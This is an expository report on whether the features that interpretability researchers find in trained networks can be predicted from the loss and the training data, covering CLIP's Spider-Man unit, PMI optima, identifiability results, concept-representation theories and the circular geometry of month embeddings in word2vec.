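# Predicting what learned features mean from the training objective

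## What is being predicted, and from what

A neural network is a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts to lower a quantity called the training objective, or loss. Engineers choose the loss, but not what the network learns to detect as training lowers it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability researchers have looked inside trained networks and found a great many parts that correspond to recognisable things. This report is about how much of what they find could have been predicted from the loss and the training data.

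A well-known case comes from CLIP, a network for matching pictures with text that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Unit 244 in the penultimate layer of its image-processing half responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the printed word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the unit while looking at the images that most strongly activated CLIP's units. By contrast, a person-detecting unit in an older vision network, Inception v1, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

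On a generous reading, the unit represents a concept, either the character or the cluster of ideas around him, in whatever form he appears. OpenAI leaned that way when it announced the finding. It compared the unit with the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain and suggested that artificial and natural vision may share a mechanism of abstraction. On a more minimal reading, the unit detects images that tend to have similar captions. It would then respond to a photo of the costume, a fan's drawing and a film poster because CLIP learned from captions, and people write similar words under all three. The same team was more cautious in the paper, where Goh and colleagues warn that the name "concept neurons" may encourage overinterpretation. They prefer to think of such units as the visual version of topic features, which respond to things people mention in similar contexts.

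The generous view is a concept-level reading, the claim that a feature represents a concept in the world, such as a place or an emotion, across the many forms in which it appears. The story about captions is an objective-based explanation, which derives a feature's presence or content from the loss and the statistics of the training data. The two may not compete, though they appear to.

### Features, and how researchers find them

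A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that varies with some property of the input. A layer's activity is a list of numbers **a**, one per unit, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction **v** in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit, and the strength of the feature on a given input is the weighted sum **v**·**a**. Researchers turned from units to directions largely because many units are polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds strongly to several unrelated things.

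The word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the objects called features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out a worse ambiguity: "feature" can mean either a component inside the model or the thing outside that it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it stands for the content. The definition above covers only vehicles. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to predict a concept and causally affect how the model handles it. That is a fair requirement for a finished claim, but it makes the concept part of the definition, and the parties to the Spider-Man dispute disagree about the concept.

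The simplest way to learn what a feature responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. A variant, feature visualisation, adjusts an artificial image to maximise the feature's activation. Both methods show what activates the feature most strongly, but little about what activates it less.

To use a probe, researchers choose a property, such as whether a sentence is in French or English, and train a small, usually linear, model to read it from the activity of one layer. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries information about the property, though perhaps only through something correlated with it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes separated true statements from false ones well, but that accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements,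 in some cases to below chance.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. This second network rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few candidate directions from a very large set, and researchers then label the directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between these candidates and human concepts as an open question, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the candidates may be illusory or have no causal role. Newer techniques, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, translate internal activity into ordinary text.

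Researchers have to intervene to learn whether the network uses a feature. In ablation, they remove the feature and check whether the network's behaviour gets worse. If it doesn't, that proves little, because networks often have more than one way of producing the same behaviour. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the network's activity and observe the output. Yetman's example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When Nanda and colleagues added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's next-move predictions changed to suit the altered board.

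### The two training set-ups

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and scores every image against every caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which gives a grid of about a billion scores. Only the N scores on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The contrastive image-caption loss converts each row of the grid into probabilities,

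p(caption j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ),

where s_ij is the score and τ is a scaling number that training also adjusts. The penalty for image i is −log p for its true caption. The same calculation down the columns gives a penalty for each caption, according to how well it picks out its true image, and the loss is the average of the two. Blind guessing costs log 32,768, or about 10.4, per item, and perfect matching costs nothing. So what lowers the loss is any information in a picture that helps to tell its own caption from the other 32,767 in the batch, and any information in a caption that does the reverse. The image encoder never receives a clean label reading "Spider-Man". It receives a picture, and the only guide to what matters in it is a line of text that somebody happened to put beside it.

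Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are first trained on a different task. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over all positions. At a single position, the loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

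The model is nearly always a transformer, which starts with a vector for each token and adds to it twice in each layer. In these models, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation at that position alone. The running total is called the residual stream, and researchers look there for many of the features they report in language models. The model predicts the next token from the final total, so training rewards it for using whatever in the preceding text narrows down the continuation. Companies then train their chat assistants on further objectives, such as human ratings of answers, so a feature in a finished assistant may not come from the next-token loss alone.

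### What an objective could predict

Predictions about features from the training objective vary in strength. The weakest is that the model will make a particular distinction. For example, if people caption spiders differently from beetles, pictures of the two should produce different activity somewhere in CLIP.

A prediction about geometry goes further by specifying whether the distinction sits on a single unit, along a line or around a ring, and what lies near it. It is possible to predict the distinction correctly without knowing its geometry. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise their own photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they looked for a San Francisco unit and did not find one. They suspect that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

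The boldest prediction is about content, or what the feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent causal information about real-world entities or only the syntactic and distributional properties of words. The usual tests do not answer this by themselves. Yetman offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state R to represent something, z. R must carry information about z, meaning that the mutual information I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), the drop in uncertainty about R once one knows z, is above zero. The network must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to z, and R must play a causal part in that behaviour. If z is Spider-Man, evidence that these conditions hold will tend to support them equally for "the sort of image whose caption mentions Spider-Man", because the two presumably go together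 on most of the pictures in CLIP's training data. Yetman allows z to be an aspect of either the input or the world, and stays neutral on which of these language models represent.

The timing of a prediction also matters. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, made a real forecast two months before the study of the units was published. It expected, from the matching task alone, that CLIP would need to recognise a wide variety of visual concepts and connect them with their names. But this was a loose forecast about which distinctions the model would draw, and it did not mention individual units that would respond alike to a drawing and a printed word. Goh and colleagues explained such units afterwards. They argued that the text encoder can be expected to learn topic features, so either it must give them up or the image encoder must build visual counterparts. They acknowledge that these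 features only "seem natural in retrospect".

An explanation of this sort is easy to come up with if it doesn't have to rule anything out. The caption loss would have explained the result just as well if CLIP had kept one unit for the costume and another for the word, and merged them only in its final vector. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mechanics of the learning process is emerging, and that it should make quantitative predictions that experiments could falsify. The explanation of CLIP's topic features falls somewhat short of that standard.

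The loss is also never the only influence on what a model learns. Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of a deep learning system as architecture, data, task and learning rule, and the loss covers only the task. Explanations based on the objective already include the data, and they need to. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared caption training with image-only training under controlled conditions. Captions gave more transferable representations when the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and varied little, but they did harm in some practical settings that didn't meet these conditions. Goh and colleagues also had access to an early version of CLIP trained with a language-modelling objective instead of the contrastive one, and its features looked "pretty similar" to them. This is a passing remark, not a measurement,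 but if it holds up, the captions may explain more about the features than the contrastive loss does.

Architecture affects whether single units are worth inspecting. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives the units a special status. Nothing in the residual stream favours one axis over another, so features there may point in any direction. The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes of the weights, also affects the representation. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in sequence, starting from identical weights and varying the optimiser. Shampoo, a method that accounts for interactions between weights, produced a representation that occupied fewer dimensions than those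 from the common optimisers SGD and AdamW. This is a toy experiment, which they liken to a thought experiment, but in it the same loss and data led to representations with different geometry.

### Deflation

Deflation is the claim that when an objective-based explanation of a feature succeeds, the feature encodes no more than that explanation requires, and so means less than its label suggests. For unit 244, this would mean that the label "Spider-Man" overstates what the unit detects, which is pictures with a certain family of captions.

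This extra claim does not follow from the explanation. Yetman makes a parallel point about Ted Chiang's description of a language model as a blurry JPEG of the web. Yetman grants that predicting text well amounts to compressing it, but replies that compression may be how a model comes to form representations. Similarly, the most efficient way to match captions across hundreds of millions of pictures may be to recognise Spider-Man.

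Evidence can still support or undermine deflation. It supports deflation if the statistics of captions or text predict a feature's responses in detail, including the odd ones, and if the feature follows those statistics where they diverge from the concept. Unit 244's response to ordinary spiders is a small piece of evidence of this kind, because a spider shares a word with a superhero but isn't one. The evidence counts against deflation if a feature follows the concept rather than the statistics where the two diverge, or if steering changes the model's behaviour in ways that fit the thing itself and not just the vocabulary around it. Lists of a feature's strongest examples are poor evidence either way, because those examples are likely to fit both the concept and its usual captions.

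The word "requires" in the definition is ambiguous, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss and a little more knowledge of the world will often lower it further. If "requires" covers only what a crude caption-matcher would need, deflation is a strong claim and probably false of many features. Deflation becomes nearly trivial if the word covers everything that could help, including the fact that Peter Parker is Spider-Man, since the label then keeps almost all of its meaning. The claim therefore can't be tested until someone has written down a derivation from the loss and the data and specified how much knowledge it treats as required.

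## What the two loss functions fix in theory

Testing deflation requires a derivation from the loss and the data. For both training set-ups, part of it is short enough to do by hand, because one can work out exactly which outputs minimize the loss. Getting from those outputs to the features inside the network is harder, and the theorists who have tried had to add assumptions about where text comes from.

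### The lowest contrastive loss

Write g(x, y) for CLIP's score of image x and caption y after division by the scaling number τ. For very large batches, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

L = ½ E[ −log( exp g(x, y) / E_y′ exp g(x, y′) ) ] + ½ E[ −log( exp g(x, y) / E_x′ exp g(x′, y) ) ].

The outer averages run over true pairs, and the inner ones over captions y′ and images x′ drawn at random. The first half measures how well the scores predict the caption from the image. In effect, the model guesses that caption y has probability q(y | x) = p(y) exp g(x, y) / E_y′ exp g(x, y′). The average penalty is lowest when this guess equals the true probability p(y | x), which requires

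g(x, y) = log[ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + a(x),

where a(x) can be any number that depends on the image alone. By the same reasoning, the second half requires g(x, y) = log[ p(x | y) / p(x) ] + b(y). Both fractions equal p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), so a(x) must equal b(y) for every image and every caption, which is possible only if both are the same constant. The optimum is therefore

g(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant.

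The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption. It is positive if the two occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. PMI also underlies older static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

The result is well established. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state it for CLIP's two-sided loss and add that the minimum of L is minus the mutual information between images and captions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same optimum for two common contrastive losses, one of which is based on classifying each pair separately as true or false. In *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025) describe minimising the loss as matching the model's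 distributions of captions given an image, and of images given a caption, to the real ones.

Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why a trained network might not learn PMI: training can stop short of the best solution, and inner products between vectors of limited length cannot reproduce every possible table of PMI values. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) adds that PMI falls to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so a similarity score would have to extend that far to capture it. The paper concludes that good representations don't need to learn PMI, and cites newer methods that beat a standard contrastive loss without any obvious connection to PMI. This is a reason to doubt that PMI explains why the representations are useful, but the loss is still lowest at PMI.

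The probabilities in the formula are also an idealisation. If every image in CLIP's 400 million pairs occurs once, with a unique caption, then the PMI within the training set is log 400,000,000, or about 19.8, for each true pair and minus infinity for all the others. A network could reach these values by memorising the pairs. PMI explains features only if the network treats similar images as repeats of one image, and which images count as similar depends partly on the architecture.

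### Four images and two captions

A small example shows what the optimum does and doesn't require. It has four equally common images (a photo of a spider, a Spider-Man costume, the printed word "spider", and a dog) and two possible captions, "spider" and "dog". People caption each of the first three images "spider" with probability 0.9, and they caption the dog "spider" with probability 0.1. The overall probability of "spider" is therefore (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7.

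With the constant set to zero, the spider photo's best score is log(0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 0.25 with "spider" and log(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ −1.10 with "dog". The costume and the printed word have the same two best scores, so telling the three pictures apart would not lower the loss, even though they look nothing alike. On the minimal reading of unit 244, something similar happened in CLIP.

Now let the captions say a little more. Replace "spider" with two captions, one that mentions a photo and one that mentions a comic. The spider photo gets the photo caption with probability 0.8 and the comic caption with 0.1, and the costume gets them the other way round. The printed word gets each with probability 0.45, and the dog gets each with 0.05. "Dog" keeps its old probabilities. The best scores are now these:

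| Image | "spider" (two captions) | "dog" (two captions) | "spider photo" (three captions) | "spider comic" (three captions) | "dog" (three captions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider photo | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.83 | −1.25 | −1.10 |
| Spider-Man costume | 0.25 | −1.10 | −1.25 | 0.83 | −1.10 |
| Printed "spider" | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Dog | −1.95 | 1.10 | −1.95 | −1.95 | 1.10 |

A network that still scores the three spider pictures alike can get at most 0.29 below the loss for blind guessing, the same as before. The best network gets 0.44 below by using the extra words in the captions to separate the pictures, though it still gives all three a low score with "dog". Real captions presumably also have some words common to all three kinds of picture and some that distinguish them, so the loss favours both a shared spider feature and finer ones.

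Equal scores do not require equal vectors either. Two captions constrain an image's vector only along the directions of their own vectors, and CLIP's vectors have hundreds of dimensions. A network could store the difference between the costume and the printed word in the remaining dimensions without raising the loss. A large and varied set of captions leaves much less room for this.

Uesaka and colleagues also analyze a linear classifier on the image vectors whose weights for each class, such as dogs, are the average of the vectors of a matching set of captions. They prove that if the scores equal PMI, this classifier is close to the best possible classifier of any kind, provided that the probability of each caption set tracks the probability of its class and that, within a class, the choice of caption hardly depends on the image. If the scores miss PMI by at most Δ, the classifier's loss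 changes by at most 2Δ. So when captions mark a class, theory predicts a direction for it in CLIP's final image vector. The second condition is strict, and detailed captions violate it, but Uesaka and colleagues argue that it roughly holds for bare templates such as "a photo of a dog".

### The lowest next-token loss

For a language model, let p(y | x) be the true probability that token y follows context x, and q(y | x) the model's estimate. The average loss in that context is

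−Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's estimate q is from the true conditional distribution p, and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs p.

The model computes its estimate from inner products, much as CLIP does. It turns the context into a final vector h(x), keeps an output vector w(y) for every token, and sets q(y | x) proportional to exp(h(x)·w(y)). At the optimum, as *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) writes it,

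h(x)·w(y) = log p(y | x) + b(x),

where b(x) depends on the context alone. Since log p(y | x) is the PMI of x and y plus log p(y), this is nearly the contrastive optimum again, with an added term for how common the token is.

If a sum and a trivia question both have the answer 7, and every possible next token has the same probability after both, then minimizing next-token loss requires the difference between any two tokens' scores to be the same in both contexts. The final vector doesn't need to encode whether the context was a sum or a trivia question, though the model may need that information to predict later tokens.

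The PMI view also suggests that next-token training should devote some directions to style. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* points out that a passage and its continuation come from the same document, and so share an author's wording and style. The paper offers a heuristic argument rather than a theorem, but an experiment could refute the prediction.

### What the optimum leaves free

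Multiplying every context vector h(x) by an invertible matrix G, and every output vector w(y) by the inverse transpose of G, leaves all the scores unchanged, so many different networks reach the same optimum. Identifiability theory studies how much the vectors can still vary in this way once the outputs are fixed. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate a known theorem that if two models with vectors of the same dimension give identical probabilities in every context, and the vectors vary enough to span the whole space (the diversity condition), then the models' final vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues consider the diversity condition easy for GPT-2 to meet, since that model has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

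An invertible linear map preserves some of what interpretability researchers look for. If a linear probe can read a property from one model's final vectors, some linear probe can read it from the other's, and parallel lines stay parallel. But angles and lengths can change greatly. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) turns two perpendicular directions into directions less than six degrees apart. The next-token optimum therefore does not fix whether the feature for May lies close to the feature for June. CLIP's final vectors can vary less because they are scaled to length one. Baptista and colleagues note that CLIP's scores stay the same if both encoders' vectors rotate together. A rotation preserves angles, but it can turn a single coordinate into a mixture of hundreds, so the loss gives no coordinate of CLIP's final vector a special role.

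Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Two models with the same outputs must then agree, up to a linear map, only on the part of the space that affects the scores, and the rest can vary freely. They also prove that certain linear properties, if they lie in the part that affects the scores, hold in all models with the same outputs or in none. One such property is whether a linear probe can read off the answer to "Is the text written in English?"

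One of their lemmas restates a concept direction entirely in terms of token probabilities. Within the part of the space that counts, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference for "man" and "woman" exactly when, in every context,

log[ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = β log[ p(man | x) / p(woman | x) ]

for some fixed non-zero number β. Nothing in this equation mentions gender. Marconato and colleagues remark that the same could hold for four meaningless strings of characters, if their probabilities happened to vary together. In real text the equation can only be approximate, since a passage about card games makes "king" and "queen" likely without doing anything comparable for "man" and "woman".

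They also report that plots of a model's vectors along the directions of greatest variation regularly show parallel lines. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because large distortions in the irrelevant part of the space would dominate such a plot. Trained models seem to have more orderly geometry than their outputs require. This could be because the diversity condition holds after all, or because the architecture or the training algorithm favours some solutions over others.

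### Theories that put concepts behind the text

The derivations so far involve only tokens, captions and probabilities. To extend them to concepts, several groups assume that hidden variables generate the text, then ask what a good predictor must do with those variables.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats each concept as a yes-or-no variable. A context determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open. In the paper's example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal but leaves the gender open until the next token, "king" or "queen". The paper assumes that every token determines the values of all the concepts.

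Applied to gender, Jiang and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the model gives "king" over "queen" the same odds as "man" over "woman", and that these odds are constant across all contexts that leave gender open. The log-odds of "king" over "queen" are h(x)·(w(king) − w(queen)), where h(x) is the context vector. The king–queen and man–woman differences therefore have the same inner product with all of those context vectors, so they are identical within the space those vectors span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real concepts usually are not. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be restrictive, and a weaker version of their result covers dependent concepts.

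Their other argument concerns gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If a context establishes that a person is male, the tokens for females should have probability zero. A softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, can only approach zero as the gap between scores grows without limit, so training keeps pushing the vectors apart. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified subproblem, with an exponential loss and fixed context vectors, gradient descent eventually makes all the difference vectors for one concept point the same way. If the context vectors are also trained, from a suitable starting point, the context and output directions for the concept line up too. These results depend on how gradient descent approaches the optimum and aren't required by the optimum alone, so they are not strictly predictions from the loss.

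In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a single concept were almost parallel, with average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00, even though the concepts were linked at random. Jiang and colleagues also tested a real model, Llama 2. They computed the average difference between the context vectors of the same sentences in two languages, and compared it with the output-vector differences for 27 concepts, such as French–Spanish word pairs. Matching concepts aligned better than unmatched ones, but less closely than in the simulations. This is worthwhile evidence because the theory predicted the match between context and output directions before they measured it, whereas researchers already knew that concept directions existed. They also found that different concepts had nearly perpendicular directions, but this is weaker support because random directions in a space with thousands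 of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with more than two values and any pattern of dependence between them. Context and next token both come from the hidden concepts c, and are independent of each other once c is known. Their theorem is that the final vector is approximately

h(x) ≈ A [ log p(c = c_i | x) ]_i + b,

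where the list in brackets has one entry for every possible combination of concept values. Each entry is a log posterior, the logarithm of how probable that combination is given the context. In other words, the representation is a linear function of what an ideal reader would believe about the hidden concepts. If that is right, it explains why probes and steering work: adding a concept's direction amounts to shifting the belief about that concept.

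The map A is not invertible, however. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while the final vector has at most some thousands of dimensions. The theorem also requires several conditions besides diversity. The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. And for the tokens that the proof relies on, learning which token occurred must hardly change the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues measure this change by total variation, a distance between probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and it must shrink towards 0. Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that each token fixes every concept, so for any two different tokens the distance is exactly 1.

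The condition requires the differences between tokens to shrink, but the matrix A depends on those same differences, so the condition weakens the concept term along with the error term. The theorem does not establish that the concept term remains larger than the error term.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, linear classifiers recovered the hidden variables better as more of the data became visible, which gives the theory some support. They also tested real models, using pairs of texts for 27 concepts. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the texts' representations and checked whether it lined up with the difference between the paired representations for that concept and not with the differences for other concepts. The classifiers largely did so in Llama 2 and Pythia models. But a classifier that separates two groups of vectors will tend to point along the difference between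 them wherever the vectors come from, so this result was likely even if the theory is wrong.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concept combinations with a list of individual concepts. The final vector is approximately a linear mixture of their log posteriors, so twenty yes-or-no concepts need 40 entries instead of a million. This holds only if the context alone leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" does not meet this condition, because it leaves the ruler's gender open.

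Undoing the mixture is also ill-posed, because many sets of concepts could produce the same vectors, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. To choose among them, the method assumes that only a few concepts are active in any context. Sparse autoencoders apply a similar assumption directly to the features. In this method, however, the features stand for log probabilities, where zero means that a concept is certainly present, so the sparsity penalty has to apply to something close to the features' exponentials.

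In tests on five small models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families, the best version of the method produced features that correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with the estimates of supervised linear classifiers for the 27 concepts, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, it often did better than sparse autoencoders, but not by a statistically significant margin. It had a clearer advantage on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. These results suggest that log probabilities are useful to look for. They don't show that the loss singles out the recovered concepts, because the sparsity assumption also helped select them.

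### Hidden layers and imperfect training

These optima all concern the last vector before the output. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers only that layer, on the grounds that existing identifiability results apply only there. Unit 244 is in CLIP's penultimate layer, so the contrastive optimum does not directly constrain it. The optimum requires certain scores for the spider photo and the costume, but a network can produce those scores whether it merges the two in an early layer, in a late layer or not at all.

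*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory with a general result about hidden layers, including those of next-token predictors. Models with the same outputs have nearly the same representation at a hidden layer, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation, if the layers between it and the output roughly preserve distances. The guarantee weakens where those later layers map different patterns of activity close together. Even where it is strongest, it doesn't favour single neurons, because a rotation can spread one neuron's feature over many. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a perfect predictor can also carry extra variation in directions that its output layer ignores.

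Real models are not perfect predictors. This matters because Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can give almost identical probabilities while no linear map comes close to relating their final vectors. Their construction rearranges the clusters of context vectors along with the matching output vectors, then lengthens the output vectors. In one series, they increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a standard measure of linear similarity between their representations, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed at about 0.001. They also show that if every input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have unrelated representations. This case may be relevant to language models, because long passages of text mostly occur once in a training set, each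 with a single next token.

The problem also arises in ordinary training, at least on a small scale. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the same ten classes, with final vectors of only two dimensions. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one model and between the cars and the horses in the other. Two dimensions is unusually few, and in a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. The representations in different large language models may therefore be more similar than in the worst case, but the loss does not guarantee this.

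Marconato and colleagues add that an exact optimum may not exist. A softmax gives every token sequence a nonzero probability, but many sequences never occur in real text. A vector of fixed length may also be too short to express the true distribution. The theorems therefore describe a limit that training can approach but probably not reach.

### Are the concepts assumed or derived?

Jiang and colleagues, and Liu's group in both of its papers, assume that hidden concepts generate the text and conclude that the network represents those concepts. The content of the representation therefore comes from the assumption. The theorems derive its form, which is linear and, in the two later papers, tracks log posteriors.

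Liu and colleagues' proof applies to any discrete hidden variables that meet its conditions, including very unnatural ones. They describe the variables as human-interpretable, but the proof doesn't rely on this. For example, if the variables are royalty and gender, we can replace gender with a contrived variable that is "yes" for male royals and female commoners and "no" for everyone else. The new pair generates exactly the same text, because anyone who knows one pair of values can work out the other. The 2025 theorem then gives the same log posteriors in a different order, so it gives no basis for preferring gender to the contrived variable.

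The way people write favours gender over the contrived variable. Writers often reveal a person's gender without revealing whether the person is royal, but they hardly ever reveal the contrived variable on its own. This matters in Jiang and colleagues' model because a concept's difference vectors align through contexts that settle that concept alone. This would be a real explanation, but it depends on facts about the text that somebody would have to measure. Marconato and colleagues avoid the issue by taking no position on hidden concepts, and they still derive shared linear properties from the token probabilities alone.

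The assumption has some basis, though, because what people write depends partly on how the world is. If a fact about the world shapes a text and the context nearly reveals that fact, a good enough predictor can use it to predict the text. This partly supports a concept-level reading. But Spider-Man and the topic that writers have in mind when they mention spiders and superheroes would both qualify as hidden variables, and a theorem that holds for either does not determine which of them a direction represents.

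## Predicting the geometry of months, years and places from word counts

Static word embeddings are simple enough that researchers can start from the loss and the word counts and derive a shape they can plot. The best-developed cases are months, years and US states, for which the theory predicts where each word should lie relative to the others.

### What word2vec learns

Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec in 2013. It learns static embeddings from pairs of words that occur near each other in a text, with one treated as the word and the other as its context. Training raises the inner product of the two vectors in each real pair. For each real pair, it also draws k random contexts and lowers the inner products of their vectors with the word's vector. The loss uses 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the inner product, as the probability that a pair is real.

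Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the best value of x for a single pair. Real text pushes x up in proportion to P(w, c), the frequency of the pair, and random drawing pushes it down in proportion to k P(w) P(c). The two balance when exp(x) = P(w, c) / (k P(w) P(c)), so

x = log[ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k.

This is PMI minus a constant, much as for CLIP, with a word and its context in place of an image and its caption.

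The result holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to reach its best value independently. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so training can only approximate those values. Its approximation differs from the one closest to the PMI table in squared error. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared the two with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. On a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec got 68.0% right and the squared-error approximation got 8.4%. The squared-error method uses too much of its limited capacity to fit pairs of words that rarely occur together, whose PMI is extremely negative.

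Karkada and colleagues simplified the loss instead. They replaced it with its fourth-order approximation around zero and chose weights that keep very common words from dominating. Up to a constant, the loss is then proportional to the squared difference between the table of inner products and a matrix M with entries

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur in the same stretch of text. For most pairs M is close to PMI. If two words occur together twice as often as by chance, PMI is 0.69 and M is 0.67. But if they never occur together, M is only −2. Embeddings computed directly from M got 66.3% of the analogies right, nearly as many as word2vec.

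The best d-dimensional vectors for this simplified loss have an exact formula. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers v, one per word, that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. The embedding uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as its axes, and a word's coordinate on each axis is √λ times its entry in the eigenvector. If the vectors start out very small and random, training learns these axes one at a time, largest eigenvalue first. When trained on Wikipedia, the first three axes corresponded to biography, government and geography. By about the hundredth, the words closest to an axis no longer had an obvious theme.

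### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this result to words for times and places. They assume that how much more often two months co-occur than chance would predict depends only on the interval between them. March and May should then have the same entry in M as June and August, and December and January the same entry as any other adjacent months. They call this translation symmetry, and the co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia fit it well.

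The circle follows in a few lines. Number the months j = 0 to 11, and let C(r) be the entry in M for two months r places apart, so that C(r) = C(12 − r). Now take a wave that completes n cycles in a year, v_j = cos(2πnj/12), and multiply it by M:

(Mv)_j = Σ_r C(r) cos(2πn(j + r)/12) = [ Σ_r C(r) cos(2πnr/12) ] cos(2πnj/12).

The second step expands the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because r months forward and r months back have the same C. The result is the original wave multiplied by the factor in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and the factor is its eigenvalue λ_n. The sine wave with the same n has the same eigenvalue, so each n normally contributes a pair of coordinates, √λ_n cos(2πnj/12) and √λ_n sin(2πnj/12), up to a common scale. The pair for n = 1 puts the months on a circle in calendar order. The wave with n = 0 is the same for every month, so subtracting the average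 removes it.

Which waves dominate depends on how quickly C falls with the interval. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. If the year runs from −1 to 1, and σ is the distance over which the excess co-occurrence falls by a factor of e, then the amplitude of the nth pair is

a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) ).

With σ = 1, which is half a year, the first three amplitudes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The formula is exact only for many closely spaced words, but it is nearly right for twelve months. Their second amplitude is 0.54 times the first, and the formula gives 0.52.

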